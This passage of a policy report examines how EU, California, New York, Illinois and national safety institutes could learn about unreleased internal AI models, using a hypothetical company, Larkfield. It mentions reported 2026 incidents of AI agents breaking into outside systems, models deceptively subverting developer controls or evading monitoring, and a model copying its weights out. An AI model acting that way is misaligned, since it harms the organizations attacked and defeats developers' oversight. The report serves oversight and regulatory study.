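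After release, Measure 7.6 requires a company to update its Model Report whenever it has reason to think that its case for accepting the risks no longer holds. Further training, new tools or a material change in how the company uses the model could all be grounds for an update. Moving a released model from customer service to running Larkfield's experiments might qualify, but only if the change undermined that case. A signatory must also update the report for each of its most capable models on the market at least every six months, unless the model has not changed, a more capable one will follow within a month, or the model is no riskier than one the AI Office already knows. Each update includes the outline of future plans again. A successor that Larkfield did not foresee in January might therefore first appear in a Model Report in July, although a separate notice under Article 52 could reveal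 it sooner.

### Incident reports

Incident reports can arrive much faster. After learning that its model was involved, a signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. Such breaches include the theft or escape of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The limit is 10 days for a death and 15 for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. The first report must identify the model, so an incident could reveal an internal one. An analysis of the cause may follow later, and the final report is due within 60 days after the company resolves the incident.

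In the summer of 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organizations' systems during tests. According to *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* in The Indian Express, Commission officials said both companies had told them about the incidents before making them public. The Commission did not yet have its enforcement powers, so the companies reported without the threat of a fine.

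### Signatories and everyone else

Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the companies on the Commission's list of signatories. The Commission writes that most providers of the most advanced models have signed the Code and are carrying it out. The signatories include the companies behind most of the documented hidden leads, but the Commission's wording implies that some providers are outside the Code.

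A company that does not sign the Code still has to obey the Act. It must give notice under Article 52 and keep the documentation that Article 53 requires. If its model poses systemic risk, Article 55 also requires it to evaluate the model, reduce the risks, protect the model against intruders and report serious incidents. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, written by a lawyer whose firm represents providers, says that the AI Office expects such companies to comply with the Code's three chapters in another way.

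A company that has not signed the Code has not promised to provide the documents it lists by the dates it sets. The company might describe a model's risks without explaining how it used that model to develop others, and officials would have to request the explanation. Even for signatories, the Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the AI Act.

### Powers since August 2026

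For the first year after the model rules took effect, the AI Office relied mainly on discussions with providers about their practices, which it calls technical compliance dialogues. It still regards these as its "first tool of choice," but since August 2, 2026, it has also been able to compel answers.

Under Article 91, the Commission can demand documents and any additional information it needs to judge whether a provider complies with Articles 53 and 55. According to Mondaq, each request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and warn of possible fines. Such a request would be the most direct way to learn about a hidden lead. An official could ask Larkfield which unreleased models helped to train its product, or how much of its computing power goes to automated research. Larkfield could object that such questions have nothing to do with compliance.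 For a model with systemic risk, the office could reply that a provider cannot assess the risks properly without considering such facts.

If the answers are insufficient, the Commission can evaluate the model under Article 92. It can request access through a programming interface or by other technical means, including source code. Tests would show what the model can do, and the code might also show how the company made it. But the article provides for access to the model, and a court might have to decide whether this includes the separate programs that select the data and run the training, which would contain many unpublished techniques. A Commission implementing regulation sets out procedures for obtaining access and for appointing independent experts to evaluate models on the Commission's behalf.

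Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that Article 101 provides for fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage is the higher limit for any company with a turnover above €500 million. If Larkfield had a turnover of €20 billion, it would risk a fine of up to €600 million. According to Mondaq, a provider can be fined for ignoring a request, giving a misleading answer or obstructing an evaluation. The Commission can also require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but that would not much worry a company that didn't intend to sell it.

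The office can also get information from inside a company. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced a secure tool that lets people who work with AI providers report possible violations. An employee could use it to reveal a model that the company should have notified the Commission about, and the Commission could then designate the model or send a request.

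The office has limited staff for this work. Forty of its 140 staff members work on AI safety, according to the title of Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. A panel of 60 independent experts supports them. In September 2026 the Commission was still building secure environments in which to test advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Until those are ready, the office depends heavily on outside experts and on what companies tell it. Some of the Act's supporters worry about that dependence. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarizes an open letter from civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, who want the EU to develop the ability to verify companies' claims about compute and test results.

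### The first requests for information

Sources disagree about when the office first used its new powers. Mätzler writes that it sent the first requests on August 24, 2026, while Mondaq gives the date as August 29. The later date cannot be right, because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on August 26, citing a spokesman, that the Commission had sent requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Mondaq's date probably comes from a LinkedIn post about the enforcement effort by Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology. August 29 was a Saturday, and *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (Boursorama, 2026) mentions that she posted that weekend.

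The requests mainly covered two subjects. One was safety and security, including the use of independent evaluators and the monitoring of models already on the market. The other was copyright and the summaries of training data that all providers of general-purpose models must publish. Mondaq reports that the copyright questions went to more than 30 companies that had neither published such summaries nor joined the informal dialogues. Boursorama gives the same figure for the requests as a whole. Mätzler adds that providers of models with systemic risk were also asked about Article 55.

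The Commission did not publish a list of recipients. In October, Virkkunen confirmed that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies, according to dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026).

The legal form of the requests is less clear. Mätzler reports that their title was "Simple request for information." The Commission can also make a request by formal decision, and Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* noted in October that the form of the letters to OpenAI and Anthropic was not public. Mondaq describes simple requests about AI systems as voluntary, with fines only for misleading replies, but for general-purpose models it lists ignoring a request among the grounds for a fine. The dpa report also calls the requests binding, so a provider would take a considerable risk by not replying.

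The companies replied, and their replies led to more questions. Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that on Friday, November 6, the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic specific questions about the summer's incidents, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). It asked how many incidents there had been, which had occurred in Europe, and which models were responsible. According to Uuk, it also asked how the companies had changed their safety practices, and about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. The last question could lead to information about techniques, since a new training method might be why people can no longer follow a model's reasoning.

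Explaining the second round, Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission still had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) were doing. This is a problem for any deadline that starts when a company becomes aware of its model's involvement.

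Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. It cited unnamed sources and dated the questions about the incidents to October. A Commission spokesperson said only that officials were assessing the replies. The requests had not yet led to a fine or a public finding of a breach. It is still disputed whether the Act covers unreleased models, and the companies may argue that it does not cover those still in testing.

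The published accounts do not mention any questions about how far ahead a company's internal models are or how much of its research those models do. The AI Office is at least following the automation of AI research. According to Uuk, in November it presented the Act's Advisory Forum with a review of technological developments that covered AI R&D automation, capabilities and incidents.

### What each document would show

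The following table assumes that the company has signed the Code and answers honestly. The column on internal models covers models the company has not released.

| Document | When the AI Office gets it | Internal model | Unpublished technique | Use in AI research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 52 notice | Within two weeks after the company knows the model will qualify | Its existence and approximate training compute | Nothing directly | Nothing |
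| Article 53 documentation | On request, normally after release | Possibly its name, if it generated training data for a released model | General description of methods, and figures that may suggest an efficiency gain | Little, apart from help with training data |
| Framework | Within five business days after the company confirms it | Estimated date of a model above the current risk tier | Nothing specific | Only as part of a risk assessment |
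| Model Report | By release, or up to 15 business days later | Outline of how more advanced models may differ | High-level training method, and advances that change systemic risk | Description of how the released model helped to develop others, without amounts |
| Model Report update | At least every six months for the most capable models on the market, with exceptions | Revised outline of future models | New advances that change systemic risk | Material changes in use |
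| Incident report | 2 to 15 days after the company learns of its model's involvement | Identity of the model involved | Only if it helps to explain the incident | Only if the incident arose from it |
| Reply under Article 91 | By the deadline in the request | Whatever officials ask about, if it bears on compliance | Same | Same |
| Article 92 evaluation | After access, usually if earlier answers are insufficient | Measured capabilities | Possibly, through source code | Ability to do research, but not how much it does |

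## State laws that require reports on internal use

California's SB 53 and the newer laws in New York and Illinois explicitly mention internal use, whereas European officials might have to persuade a court that the AI Act covers a model its developer never releases. All three states require the largest developers to send an agency regular, confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks of using their models internally. But the provisions that create this duty do not specify any facts about a model that the summaries must include.

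### Who has to report in California

Governor Gavin Newsom approved SB 53 on September 29, 2025, according to the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025). The law applies to frontier models, which the enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The count includes the developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward). Larkfield's model, at 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, is below the threshold, but another 7 × 10²⁵ operations of reinforcement learning would bring the total to 1.06 × 10²⁶ and make it a frontier model. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed the threshold today, and analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

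A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model and intends to use that much compute on it. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates also had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Only large frontier developers have to publish a safety framework and send summaries about internal use to the state.

The revenue test leaves out laboratories that are funded by investors and sell nothing, though such a laboratory could easily have a hidden lead. It could train the strongest model in the world and use it in secret for years without having to send California periodic reports. It would have to report critical safety incidents, but it would not face SB 53's civil penalties for failing to do so, because those apply only to large frontier developers. A company whose sales first pass $500 million during 2027 would not take on the heavier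 duties until January 2028.

SB 53 also does not require developers to give notice of a large training run, as Article 52 of the AI Act does. Larkfield could become a frontier developer, finish its training run and begin testing the model before it had to send California anything about that model.

### What the public gets

Two of SB 53's documents are public. The first is the transparency report, which a company must publish by the time it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. A company deploys a model when it gives outsiders the model to use, alter, copy or build into other software. Use by Larkfield's own engineers doesn't count, and neither does giving the model to METR for testing, because the law excludes access whose main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A limited release probably counts, such as the one in April 2026, when Anthropic gave Claude Mythos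 Preview to a small set of cybersecurity partners for their own work and had no plans to sell it generally.

Every frontier developer's transparency report must include basic product information, such as the model's release date, supported languages, intended uses and any restrictions. A large frontier developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, and explain how far outside evaluators were involved. It doesn't have to disclose the training compute, the training method or how long its staff had been using the model. The report might still reveal a dangerous capability unknown to outsiders, but only around the time the model is released to customers.

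The second public document is the frontier AI framework, in which a large frontier developer explains how it manages catastrophic risks. Three of the ten topics the law lists concern internal models: how the company reviews risks before it deploys a model or decides to "use it extensively internally," how it protects unreleased weights from theft, and how it manages the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. Carnegie Endowment (2025) connects this last risk to growing concern about AI systems that evade controls. The company must review its framework every year and publish and justify any material change within 30 days.

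A framework describes procedures rather than specific models. A reader of Larkfield's framework could learn that the company tests whether each new model can help with biological weapons, but not that a new model exists.

SB 53 does not define "extensively." Larkfield could give its model to forty researchers for two months, call this a trial and postpone the review. It could also define the word in its own framework, for instance as use by more than 100 employees. That definition would bind Larkfield, because the law requires a company to follow its framework, but the law doesn't limit how high Larkfield could set the number.

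### The confidential summary

The law's most relevant requirement for hidden leads is that a large frontier developer must summarize "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from its internal use of frontier models and send the summary to the Office of Emergency Services, which manages California's response to disasters. The summary is due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company specifies in writing. This requirement does not include the word "extensively", so an assessment of a small trial should go into the summary too.

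An earlier version of the bill required public disclosure of internal-use risk assessments. *SB53 APCP analysis September 2025* (2025), a legislative committee's analysis available from California Compute, lists the removal of this requirement among the late amendments. The change left the emergency office as the only required recipient of the assessments.

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk limits what the summary has to discuss. The risk must be a foreseeable and material one that a frontier model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. It must also arise in one of three ways:

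- The model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, the model carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

The list does not include a lead in research speed. If Larkfield's model did half of the company's research, Larkfield would have to address this in the summary only to the extent that it made one of these harms more likely. Economic power does not count either. The law expressly excludes losses in share value, so Larkfield could ruin its competitors with a secret model without creating a catastrophic risk as the law defines it.

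Within these limits, the company decides how much to write. The law does not require the summary to give the number of internal models, their names or test scores, the compute or methods behind them, how much research they do, or when staff began using them. Suppose Larkfield's entire filing reads: "We assessed the risks of our internal use of frontier models under our published framework and found them acceptable." Officials could object that this is hardly a summary of an assessment, and the Attorney General could sue, arguing that it is not a "compliant document." But the law has no list of required contents for a court to judge the filing against.

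The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they are reasonable and made in good faith. Larkfield could not deny having a dangerous new model, so saying little would be safer.

Another difficulty is that the word "any" makes the sentence require summaries only of assessments that exist. The duty to assess comes from the company's framework, which must explain how the company assesses the risks of internal use and which the company must follow. If Larkfield commits in its framework to assessing each new model before extensive use, California should receive a summary of each assessment. If Larkfield commits to one overall assessment a year, three of the four quarterly filings might contain nothing new.

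The office must limit access to the summary to staff with a specific need to know, and the summary is exempt from the Public Records Act. The law requires the office to review incident reports from companies, but does not require it to review internal-use summaries. It also allows the office and the Attorney General to share incident reports and reports from employees with the Legislature, the governor and the federal government, but that provision does not mention internal-use summaries. Officials might find another legal basis for sharing the summaries, but a cautious state lawyer would probably advise against it. If officials followed that advice, the federal government would not learn about Larkfield's model from this source.

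### How long California might wait

Suppose Larkfield files on March 31, 2027, and its researchers start using a new model the next day. The next quarterly summary is due on June 30, so California may not learn of the model for 90 days. If Larkfield has not finished its risk assessment by then, there is no new assessment to summarize, and the model may first appear in the September 30 filing, after 182 days. The wait would also be 182 days if Larkfield had told the office that it would report every six months. Larkfield would need to argue that this schedule was reasonable, but it would not need California's approval.

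Release could shorten the wait. If Larkfield put the model on sale on June 15, it would have to publish the transparency report by that date, 75 days after internal use began, and officials would learn of the model at the same time as the public.

The law might require a company to report earlier, because it says the company communicates its schedule to the office "with written updates, as appropriate." An official could argue that a powerful new model is an appropriate occasion for an update on risk. Larkfield's position fits the grammar at least as well, since the phrase can mean only that a company should write again if it changes its schedule.

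Filing dates can determine whether a confidential report is due before the public learns of a model. According to Delaney and colleagues, Anthropic's staff had an early version of Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026, 42 days before the public announcement. Anthropic's filing dates are not public. But if a company files every 91 days and starts internal use at a time unrelated to its filing dates, the chance that a filing falls within those 42 days is 42/91, or about 46 percent. In the other 54 percent of cases, the public would learn of the model before the report was due.

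In August 2026 OpenAI called for extending SB 53 to models that are still in training or evaluation. This would close a gap, because the law does not define internal use, and a company can argue that testing a model is not yet using it. For example, the model that Larkfield's researchers received on April 1 might have been in testing since February. But wider coverage alone would not make the reports faster. That would require a deadline that starts when training ends or internal use begins.

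### Incidents inside the company

SB 53 requires faster reports of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer has 15 days after discovering one to tell the office, and 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The developer is asked on the report form whether the incident was associated with internal use, so a report could disclose that an unreleased model exists.

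However, few incidents would qualify. Late amendments limited some categories to incidents that result in harm, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Theft of a model's weights and loss of control over a model count only if they lead to death or bodily injury. If a thief secretly copied Larkfield's best internal model, the theft would end Larkfield's hidden lead, but it would not count as a critical safety incident until someone was hurt.

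Deception by the model is the only category that does not require harm. The model must use deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such behavior, and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The break-ins of summer 2026 would have been reportable under this category only if the models had also deceived their own developers. Without such deception, a break-in that hurts no one and does less than $1 billion of damage is not a critical safety incident.

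### New York's registration and agreed schedule

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 19, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Hochul had negotiated changes with lawmakers, and on March 27, 2026, she signed an amendment that replaced the original text, so earlier commentary may describe provisions that no longer exist. The new version is much closer to California's law, as the title of Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* suggests. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the state's official code in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026).

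The final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats SB 53's thresholds and most of its definitions, but differs on several points that affect hidden leads.

One is a registration requirement. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file at a new office within the Department of Financial Services, so the duty applies before release. The statement must identify the company, its New York offices, its main owners and three contact people, but it does not have to mention any model. The office can ask for more, because the statement must contain "all the information required by the office." Officials might use this power to request a list of frontier models in training or internal use. If they did, a new internal model could require a new filing, because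 companies must renew their statements every two years and whenever the information materially changes. The law also gives the office rulemaking authority, as Pozza, Scott and White (2026) point out in the journal version of the Wiley article. SB 53 gives California's emergency office the much narrower power to designate federal rules that can replace the state's incident reporting.

New York's office also has more control over timing. Summaries of internal-use risk are due every three months unless the office agrees to another schedule, so it could refuse a request from Larkfield to report every six months. Even with quarterly filings, a model that entered internal use the day after a filing could go unreported for 90 days.

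The office may share the summaries with other governmental entities at its discretion, and the text does not limit these to New York agencies. Of the three laws, only this one expressly allows officials to share internal-use summaries. Large frontier developers also each pay a proportional share of the office's operating costs, which can fund hiring people who can interpret what the companies send.

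However, the Act covers only frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. If Larkfield trained its hidden model in California and only staff there used it, the Act would not cover the model, even though Larkfield sold an older one in Manhattan. If engineers in a New York office used the model remotely, officials could argue that it was operating partly in the state. California's law has no such territorial provision. Because many leading developers have their headquarters in California, its law will usually matter more for purely internal models.

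### Illinois and the uncertain start of its summaries

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's Senate Bill 315 (SB 315) in July 2026. The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as the legislature sent it to him, uses the same compute and revenue thresholds and requires the same kind of internal-use summary, which goes to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. The law is best known for requiring annual independent audits from 2028. The audits will cover the internal-use summary, because it is in the same section as the other duties that auditors must check.

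Illinois defines deployment more narrowly than California does. Both states exclude outside access given mainly for developing or evaluating a model, but Illinois also excludes access given mainly for researching it. If Larkfield let ten university laboratories study its unreleased model for a year, it would have a good argument that it owed Illinois no transparency report.

Law firms disagree about when some of the duties begin. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists the state disclosure requirement and the whistleblower rules under January 2027, and the framework and audits a year later. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* gives the same dates for the disclosure statements, the framework and the audits, but lists whistleblower protection and incident reports under January 2028. Its table omits the internal-use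 summary. The provision that requires the summary has no start date, while neighboring provisions on the framework and the audit expressly begin in 2028. This suggests that the summaries are due from January 2027, when the law as a whole takes effect. A company might object that it cannot summarize assessments under a framework it does not yet need to have. That objection would be weak for Larkfield, because California already requires it to have a framework.

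The table compares the duties most relevant to an unreleased model.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with main duties from 2028 |
| Registration before development | None | Disclosure statement, renewed at least every two years | Annual disclosure statement |
| Schedule for internal-use summary | Three months, or another reasonable schedule that the company sets | Three months, or another reasonable schedule with the office's agreement | Three months, or another reasonable schedule, with a role for the agency's agreement |
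| Express power to share the summary | No | Yes, with other governmental entities | Not in the provision on sharing incident reports |
| Ordinary deadline for incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

*Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, by Latham & Watkins, is the source for the Illinois penalties. The 72-hour limits in New York and Illinois start when a company has good reason to believe that an incident has occurred, so it can't finish a long investigation before reporting. But both states define a critical safety incident as California does, and most events inside a laboratory would still fall outside that definition.

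### Filings, enforcement and federal pressure

Outsiders cannot check how many internal-use summaries California has received, because the law exempts them from public records requests. From January 1, 2027, the emergency office must publish an annual report with anonymous, combined information about critical safety incidents, and the Attorney General must publish a similar one about reports from employees. But the law does not require any statistics on internal-use summaries, so the public may be unable to tell whether the quarterly reports are working as intended.

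Enforcement would be easier to notice, since the Attorney General has to bring a civil action to collect a penalty. The penalties are small for the companies concerned. Late amendments reduced the maximum from $10 million to $1 million per violation, and Larkfield, with an annual turnover of €20 billion, takes in about that much every half hour. The legal costs and bad publicity of a lawsuit would probably matter more to Larkfield than the penalty.

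Supporters and critics of SB 53 judge it by different standards. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three state laws by John Bailey, considers mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on press reports, employee tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. The critics have the stronger case on hidden leads, because breaking a public promise can embarrass a company only if outsiders can see what it is doing, and they usually can't when the model is internal.

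California is still working out how to apply the law. In November 2026 Singer and colleagues listed questions that the state's early choices would help settle, including which companies should fall under such policies and how detailed frameworks should be. They also wrote that California would need to respond to the possibility that AI fully automates AI research. The state may be gaining some expertise for this, because one member of their writing group, Michael Chen, has since joined the Office of Emergency Services. By January 1, 2027, the Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of frontier models and developers. It must consider, among other things, whether outsiders can verify who is covered, so it could address the problem of companies without revenue.

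Newsom had said the bill "does a little, not enough," and in November 2026 he proposed measures including mandatory outside oversight and a cap on recursive self-improvement (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template*).

The federal government could weaken these laws before officials learn how well they work. The Associated Press' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging ahead* (2026) reported in June that states were increasingly regulating AI, six months after President Donald Trump had warned them not to. Mondaq's *Congress And State Lawmakers Are Racing To Keep Up With AI* (2026) found that his executive order against state AI laws had not yet displaced the frontier laws. It also described the draft Great American AI Act, which would preempt certain state laws on AI development for three years. Congress had not passed a comprehensive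 AI law by September 1, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026).

SB 53 lets companies follow an equivalent federal rule on incident reporting instead of California's, if the emergency office designates that rule. They would still have to send summaries of internal use, which a different section requires. The law also does not apply where federal law preempts it or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. If the Pentagon hired Larkfield to adapt Larkfield's hidden model and the contract forbade the company to discuss the work, California might receive no summary of the risks, even though the Pentagon would know about the model.

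### A fuller report

Delaney and colleagues have written a guide for companies that want to send more than the law requires. They call the California and New York laws "minimal" and propose a single standard that would also fit the EU's Code of Practice. The standard centers on a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that using a model internally is acceptably safe.

The argument has to cover both the danger that a model acts harmfully on its own initiative and the danger that an employee or contractor misuses, steals or tampers with it. For each danger, the company examines means, motive and opportunity. Larkfield might argue that its model cannot copy its own weights to an outside server (means), that it did not try to in tests where it seemed to be unwatched (motive), and that the network would block the transfer anyway (opportunity). According to the guide,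 arguments from lack of means will probably weaken first, since models keep getting more capable, and arguments from lack of opportunity are strongest when the company regularly attacks its own safeguards to test them.

For hidden leads, the most valuable part is the evidence about means. Besides scores on difficult benchmarks, companies would report measures of how much their models contribute to research:

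- the share of programming tasks in the company's own code that the model can complete;
- the compute spent on experiments that AI models designed and coded, compared with experiments by people;
- spending on running models for AI research, compared with researchers' salaries;
- the yearly percentage fall in the compute needed to reach a given level of performance.

The last figure would show the size of an unpublished advance without revealing the method. If Larkfield's secret way of selecting data halved the compute needed for a given score, and nothing else changed that year, Larkfield would report a fall of 50 percent. Officials would know the company had found something important, and they could ask what it was. The guide would also have companies disclose how much of a model's reasoning people can read, and whether training has made that reasoning harder to monitor.

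Companies would report when risk changes as well as on a regular schedule. A model would be covered if it poses a higher risk than any the developer has released, because it is more capable, has fewer safeguards, or was trained in a new way that makes bad intentions harder to rule out. If such a model undermines the previous safety case, the company would send an update within 14 days. It would also report every quarter, in case many small changes have added up to a large one. In the earlier example, California would learn of Larkfield's new model by April 15 instead of June 30, 76 days sooner.

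| | Legal minimum in California | Guide by Delaney and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| New, riskier internal model | Next periodic summary, if the company has assessed it | Update within 14 days |
| Model's capabilities | Not specified | Benchmark scores and comparisons with public models |
| Use in AI research | Not specified | Uses, permissions, spending and share of experiments |
| Gains in training efficiency | Not specified | Yearly fall in compute for the same performance |
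| Evidence against the company's conclusion | Not specified | Strongest counterarguments, with uncertainties |
| Missing evidence | No explanation required | Reasons for each omitted category |

The guide calls for a good deal of sensitive information but includes some protections. Companies would describe their defenses against insiders in a separate confidential annex for regulators, because a malicious employee could use the details to evade them. Public summaries could leave out intellectual property. Not every report would need every item, and a company could refer to recent tests instead of repeating them.

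Larkfield could still keep some kinds of lead out of such a report. The guide sets its scope by risk, so it might not cover a model that is no more dangerous than Larkfield's public one, however cheaply Larkfield had trained it. The company would also decide for itself whether a new model had undermined its previous safety case, and that decision starts the 14-day deadline. Delaney and colleagues acknowledge that the value of the reports depends on whether regulators can assess them. None of the three states requires companies to follow the guide, although New York's office might be able to adopt parts of it through its rules.

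## Confidential testing by national safety institutes

The summaries that California, New York and Illinois require contain only what a company writes, but a national safety institute can run a model and measure what it does. The American institute, CAISI, and the British one, AISI, test some models before release under voluntary agreements with companies. From October 2023 to January 2025, the US government could also require companies to report models they were still training or planning to train.

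### Compulsory federal reports, 2023 to 2025

President Joe Biden created this duty in Executive Order 14110. Section 4.2 relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for the sake of national defense. Companies that were developing a powerful general-purpose model, or intended to, had to keep the Commerce Department informed about three subjects:

- their current and planned training, and how they protected it from intruders;
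- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they guarded them;
- the results of tests in which people deliberately tried to make the model do something dangerous.

Companies with very large computing clusters also had to report the clusters' location and computing power. Until the department set its own threshold, the reporting duty for models applied to those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the figure that California later adopted. Larkfield's model would therefore not have been covered unless the company planned to train it much further.

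The order's main strength for revealing hidden leads was that companies had to report when they were training a model or planned to, whether or not they meant to sell it. It did not explicitly require them to report training methods, although "planned activities" was broad enough for officials to ask about them. It also did not require figures on how much research a company's models did.

President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Linklaters' *New U.S. AI executive order favors tech innovation while prioritizing security* interprets the revocation as a sign that he wanted lighter regulation. His June 2026 order did not restore the duty. If Larkfield plans to sell its next model in Europe, the AI Act requires it to notify the European Commission of the training run within two weeks, but the US government has no comparable right to be told, even if the run takes place in California.

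### What a test can measure

A recent chemistry test illustrates what officials gain by examining a model themselves. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 questions about chemistry that could be used for good or harm. Scale AI developed it with CAISI, which the government has since renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which typically answered about 50 percent of the questions correctly, while the best reached about 67 percent. With 600 questions, chance moves a score of 67 percent by only about 4 points in either direction, so the gap reflects a real difference in ability on this kind of question.

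An institute can give an unreleased model the same test. If Larkfield's internal model scored 85 percent, officials would know that it was well ahead of the public models in this branch of chemistry, and roughly how far, without having to trust Larkfield's choice of tests. Scale's Max Fenkell told FedScoop that governments need their own tests, with questions models have never seen, because models learn the widely available ones.

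The result still depends on what the company supplies, including whether the model's safeguards are active. If Larkfield's model could answer 80 percent of the questions but refused half of them at random, testers would record 40 percent and might mistake the refusals for an inability to answer. According to Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*, developers frequently give CAISI versions with safeguards reduced or removed, which largely solves this problem.

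Effort also matters. Suppose the model completes a hard programming task in 5 percent of attempts. A tester who allows one attempt per task will record a success rate of 5 percent. Larkfield, with many more chips, can make 20 attempts and keep whichever one works. If the attempts are independent, at least one succeeds with a probability of

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

or 64 percent. Better tools can have a similar effect. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from a British defense think tank, points out that the laboratories themselves call many of their evaluations harmless stand-ins for the real danger, and acknowledge that results vary with the software around the model and with random noise.

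Models that act on their own are even harder to evaluate. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies such evaluations, told the Associated Press that earlier methods checked only the outcome, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight. A tester who does not examine every step can miss a serious mistake. The AP story, which La Nación published as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, also reported that there is still no standard process for testing how safely agents behave in the real world.

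Most of these problems make a model look weaker than it is. Testing an outdated copy has the same effect. Larkfield could hand over a version from August and keep training the model until October. A high score is therefore good evidence of a lead, but a low score may show only that the testers had too little time, too few chips or an outdated version.

Even a perfect test would not reveal the cause of the lead. Larkfield's 85 percent might come from a larger training run, a secret data selection method, or practice questions written by a stronger model that the institute has never seen. To tell which, testers would need to know at least how much compute went into training, and preferably see the data and code. OpenAI has promised some of this material to private evaluators, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

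### The agreements with CAISI and AISI

CAISI, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), announced its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI* reports that CAISI has since renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. In May 2026, CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says the new agreements provide for "pre-deployment evaluations and other research," and Knowledge Hub Media adds that they also cover assessments after release.

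Knowledge Hub Media also reports that, according to NIST, more than 40 evaluations have been completed, some of them on advanced models never available to the public. If that is right, federal officials have already examined some hidden leads directly. But several evaluations may have covered the same model, and we can't tell from the count how many of the models were internal, which companies supplied them, or whether each company offered its best one.

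AISI, which the British government set up in 2023, works on a similar basis. It receives models before deployment under voluntary agreements with the major developers, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden describe the British arrangement as more institutionalized than the American one.

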